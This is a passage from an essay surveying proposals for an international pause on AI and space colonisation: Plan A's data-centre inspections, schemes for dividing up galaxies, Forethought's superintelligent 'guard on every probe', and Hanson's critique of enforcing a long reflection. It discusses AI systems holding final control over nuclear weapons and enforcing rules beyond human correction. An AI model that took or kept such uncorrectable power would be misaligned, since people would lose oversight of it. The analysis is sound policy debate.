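Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let software improve. If an agreement to do this failed, countries would need a long time to build more computers, so the race would start more slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he points out that soldiers can destroy a data centre but can't undo the invention of an algorithm.

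### Whether it would hold

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A has detailed arrangements for inspection and destruction but no procedure for settling disputes, and asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries agree to a ban.

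A government might also destroy the computers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on advanced chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both sides' data centres. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but with AI, governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree about what is dangerous.

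The essay also questions whether China would sign. It estimates that American AI models are only about eight months ahead, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that whichever country is behind will have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but the leader will then have less reason to want one, and Kokotajlo expects the United States to be more reluctant than China. The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

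Since publishing the plan, he has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then approach China. For example, it could require them to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He thinks China would catch up only a little, because its companies copy so much from American ones. If he is right, a leader loses less by slowing down alone when its rivals depend on its discoveries. This would change once Chinese researchers, or Chinese AI, could make those discoveries themselves.

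### Shares in the galaxies

Alexander reports that the team left space out of the main scenario because it worried that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off officials in Washington. The team put this material in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The critical essay *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) describes the team's main proposals, under which governments would distribute claims to space resources widely and people could trade them for property on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also suggests releasing 10 per cent of the resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on.

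Releasing resources in stages would amount to a coordinated pause on dividing up most of the universe. If each wait is ten times as long as the last, the final tenth is released after ten billion years. If nobody could send a probe to a galaxy before its release, about a tenth of reachable galaxies would be lost by Ord's figures, nearly all of them from the last two releases. Governments could avoid most of this loss by releasing the nearest galaxies last, or by sending probes to hold galaxies until their release.

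The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine their shares in a later division of the galaxies, they will spend the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself, competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the danger. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to economic output would have this effect, because a country that stopped growing for five years while its rival's economy doubled every year would lose nearly all of its share. If everyone alive on some past date received an equal share, the same country could pause without losing any of its share, because nothing its rival did afterwards would change the division. But powerful countries with small populations might refuse such a rule.

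*Contra AI 2040* argues that Plan A's rules would encourage a scramble, because people who are rich when advanced AI arrives could buy up other people's galaxies. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner might live a thousand times as long. The essay compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse. Ordinary people received shares in state companies but mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

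The essay's preferred option is to forbid people from selling their claims. Alternatively, governments could divide up only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and assign more distant regions later through new competitions. A reader objected that people might copy themselves to win more shares. Assigning the most distant galaxies last would also put some of them out of reach because of cosmic expansion.

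A ban on sales would at least stop people from permanently giving up a galaxy before they had thought about what it was worth. But a permanent ban would also stop someone who had thought for centuries from transferring a galaxy to a better owner. A long waiting period would prevent hasty sales while still letting people sell after careful thought.

### A guard on every probe

Shares mean little if colonists can ignore them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea that the AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing. The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does almost nothing else. On Earth, a government can punish a crime after it happens, but if colonists from one galaxy conquered another, people in neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and even then they might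 not want to fight a war over it.

Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent guard, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded. The guard would stop people from seizing others' property, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, or doing anything that could destroy the universe, if physics allows that. It would let a new probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the guard and obeyed rules against racing, to keep colonists from burning up resources to get ahead of one another. Otherwise, the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

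Launches might have to wait until people had reflected enough to settle the code. Forethought suggests it may also be better to wait until technology has almost stopped improving, because people would then know what the guards needed to prevent. If everyone waited, nobody would lose stars to a rival.

The guards could not make everyone wait, however, because they control only the probes that carry them. If one country sent out unguarded probes as fast as any launched later, nobody could catch them. Every country and company able to launch probes would have to accept the rule first, and inspectors would have to check their launch sites, much as they would check data centres under Plan A. Once the guarded probes had left, the guards could enforce the rules without further cooperation between the powers at home. That would solve a problem in Hanson's model, where nobody can control colonists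 once they leave.

Forethought wants the guards to be 100 per cent reliable. If there were one in each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, and they failed independently, each guard's chance of failing would have to be less than about one in two trillion to keep the chance of even one failure below 1 per cent. Identical guards would not fail independently, since a single bug could affect all of them. Using several designs would limit the damage from any one bug but make it more likely that some galaxy had a faulty guard, and Forethought acknowledges that it can't completely avoid this trade-off.

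Forethought also admits that the guards would need to watch people closely, perhaps monitoring every large industrial facility, and that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. It would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. The guards could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to others. But nothing would then prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy, and most future lives might come after that point.

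Forethought calls the proposal "a lock-in event". A code that was too broad and too hard to change might prevent moral progress. People could find ways around a code that was too narrow, or rewrite one that was too easy to change.

### What it would take to hold everyone back

Hanson had already argued that enforcement would be the main danger, in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He points out that most irreversible change comes from many people making small choices that influence one another, rather than from a few dramatic decisions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that are enormously difficult to reverse. For example, no one decided that most people should live in cities, but moving them out now would be extremely hard. An authority that wanted to prevent all such change for centuries would have to control far more than weapons and rockets.

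Ord hoped to make humanity secure with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules. Hanson thinks that preventing irreversible change in general would require much more coordination than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war, and "really would deserve the name 'world government'". He also expects that people under such a regime would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and that many would come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the regime, it might continue forever.

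Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, adds in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that creating a global government strong enough to enforce the pause is itself one of the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) likewise argues that the long reflection sounds liberal but risks becoming illiberal in practice. It favors relying on markets and democracy instead, arguing that they would keep correcting errors and accommodating disagreement even after people have settled space.

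One reply in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that Hanson has unusual values. He doesn't mind a future with very little of what people care about today, so he has little reason to want a pause that might prevent such a future. This may explain why he thinks the benefits of a pause are small, but it doesn't answer his argument about how much power the pause would require.

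His argument is strongest against a pause on all irreversible change. He accepts that it might be possible to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times", and a ban on launching interstellar probes would fit that description fairly well. Few organisations could build the launchers, inspectors could see them, and life on Earth could continue much as before.

Limits on AI would intrude much further, because AI would do most of the work in the economy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A sets a worldwide cap on the computing that companies can offer with a full guarantee that they keep no record of what users ask. If every category of computing reached its cap, the guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. The plan also bans new advanced models that people could run on their own machines. Governments would therefore have the technical means to watch almost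 everything people did with AI, including running businesses and election campaigns. The author who replied to the essay said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private computing. He also thought surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

### Whether the agreement would lock in values

The guards' code would settle some moral questions before anyone had reflected on them for long. For example, somebody has to define suffering before a guard can prevent it. A guard that enforces property rights forever preserves the distribution of property at its launch, so the objection to permanent inequality applies to the guards too. Plan A gives AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, which is an even larger commitment. Alexander expects people to remain in charge of ordinary policy, but if they had misjudged those systems, they might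 have no way to take the weapons back.

How much an agreement locks in depends partly on how it ends. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Suppose 20 powers have agreed to a pause, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to end it. If ending the pause requires all 20 votes, the chance that it ends is about 12 per cent. If it instead expires unless all 20 vote to renew it, it will almost certainly end.

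A drawback of an expiry date is that everyone can prepare for it. Settlers camped along the Oklahoma border before noon on opening day, and Soviet scientists got new bombs ready during the test moratorium. A power that knew when launches would become legal could spend the last years of the reflection building probes. The powers could reduce this incentive by agreeing beforehand who would own what, if they could enforce the agreement, but that would make the distribution permanent.

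It would be harder to make the guards' code temporary after they left. Forethought suggests that everyone could vote to change it, but a vote that included colonists in Andromeda would take millions of years. If the people at home could change the code alone, they would keep power over every colony. If nobody could change it, the colonists would be bound by what its writers knew about morality. Delaying the launch gives people more time to improve the code, so a coordinated pause is more valuable before the guards leave than after.

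A successful agreement might also make people reason less well. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that today's standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies were conquered or had to compete. Without conquest or competition, societies might return to worse habits of thought or drift at random. An agreement that restricted only probe launches and rapid self-improvement by AI would pose less of this risk than the static world Hanson describes, since companies, countries and moral ideas could still compete on Earth.
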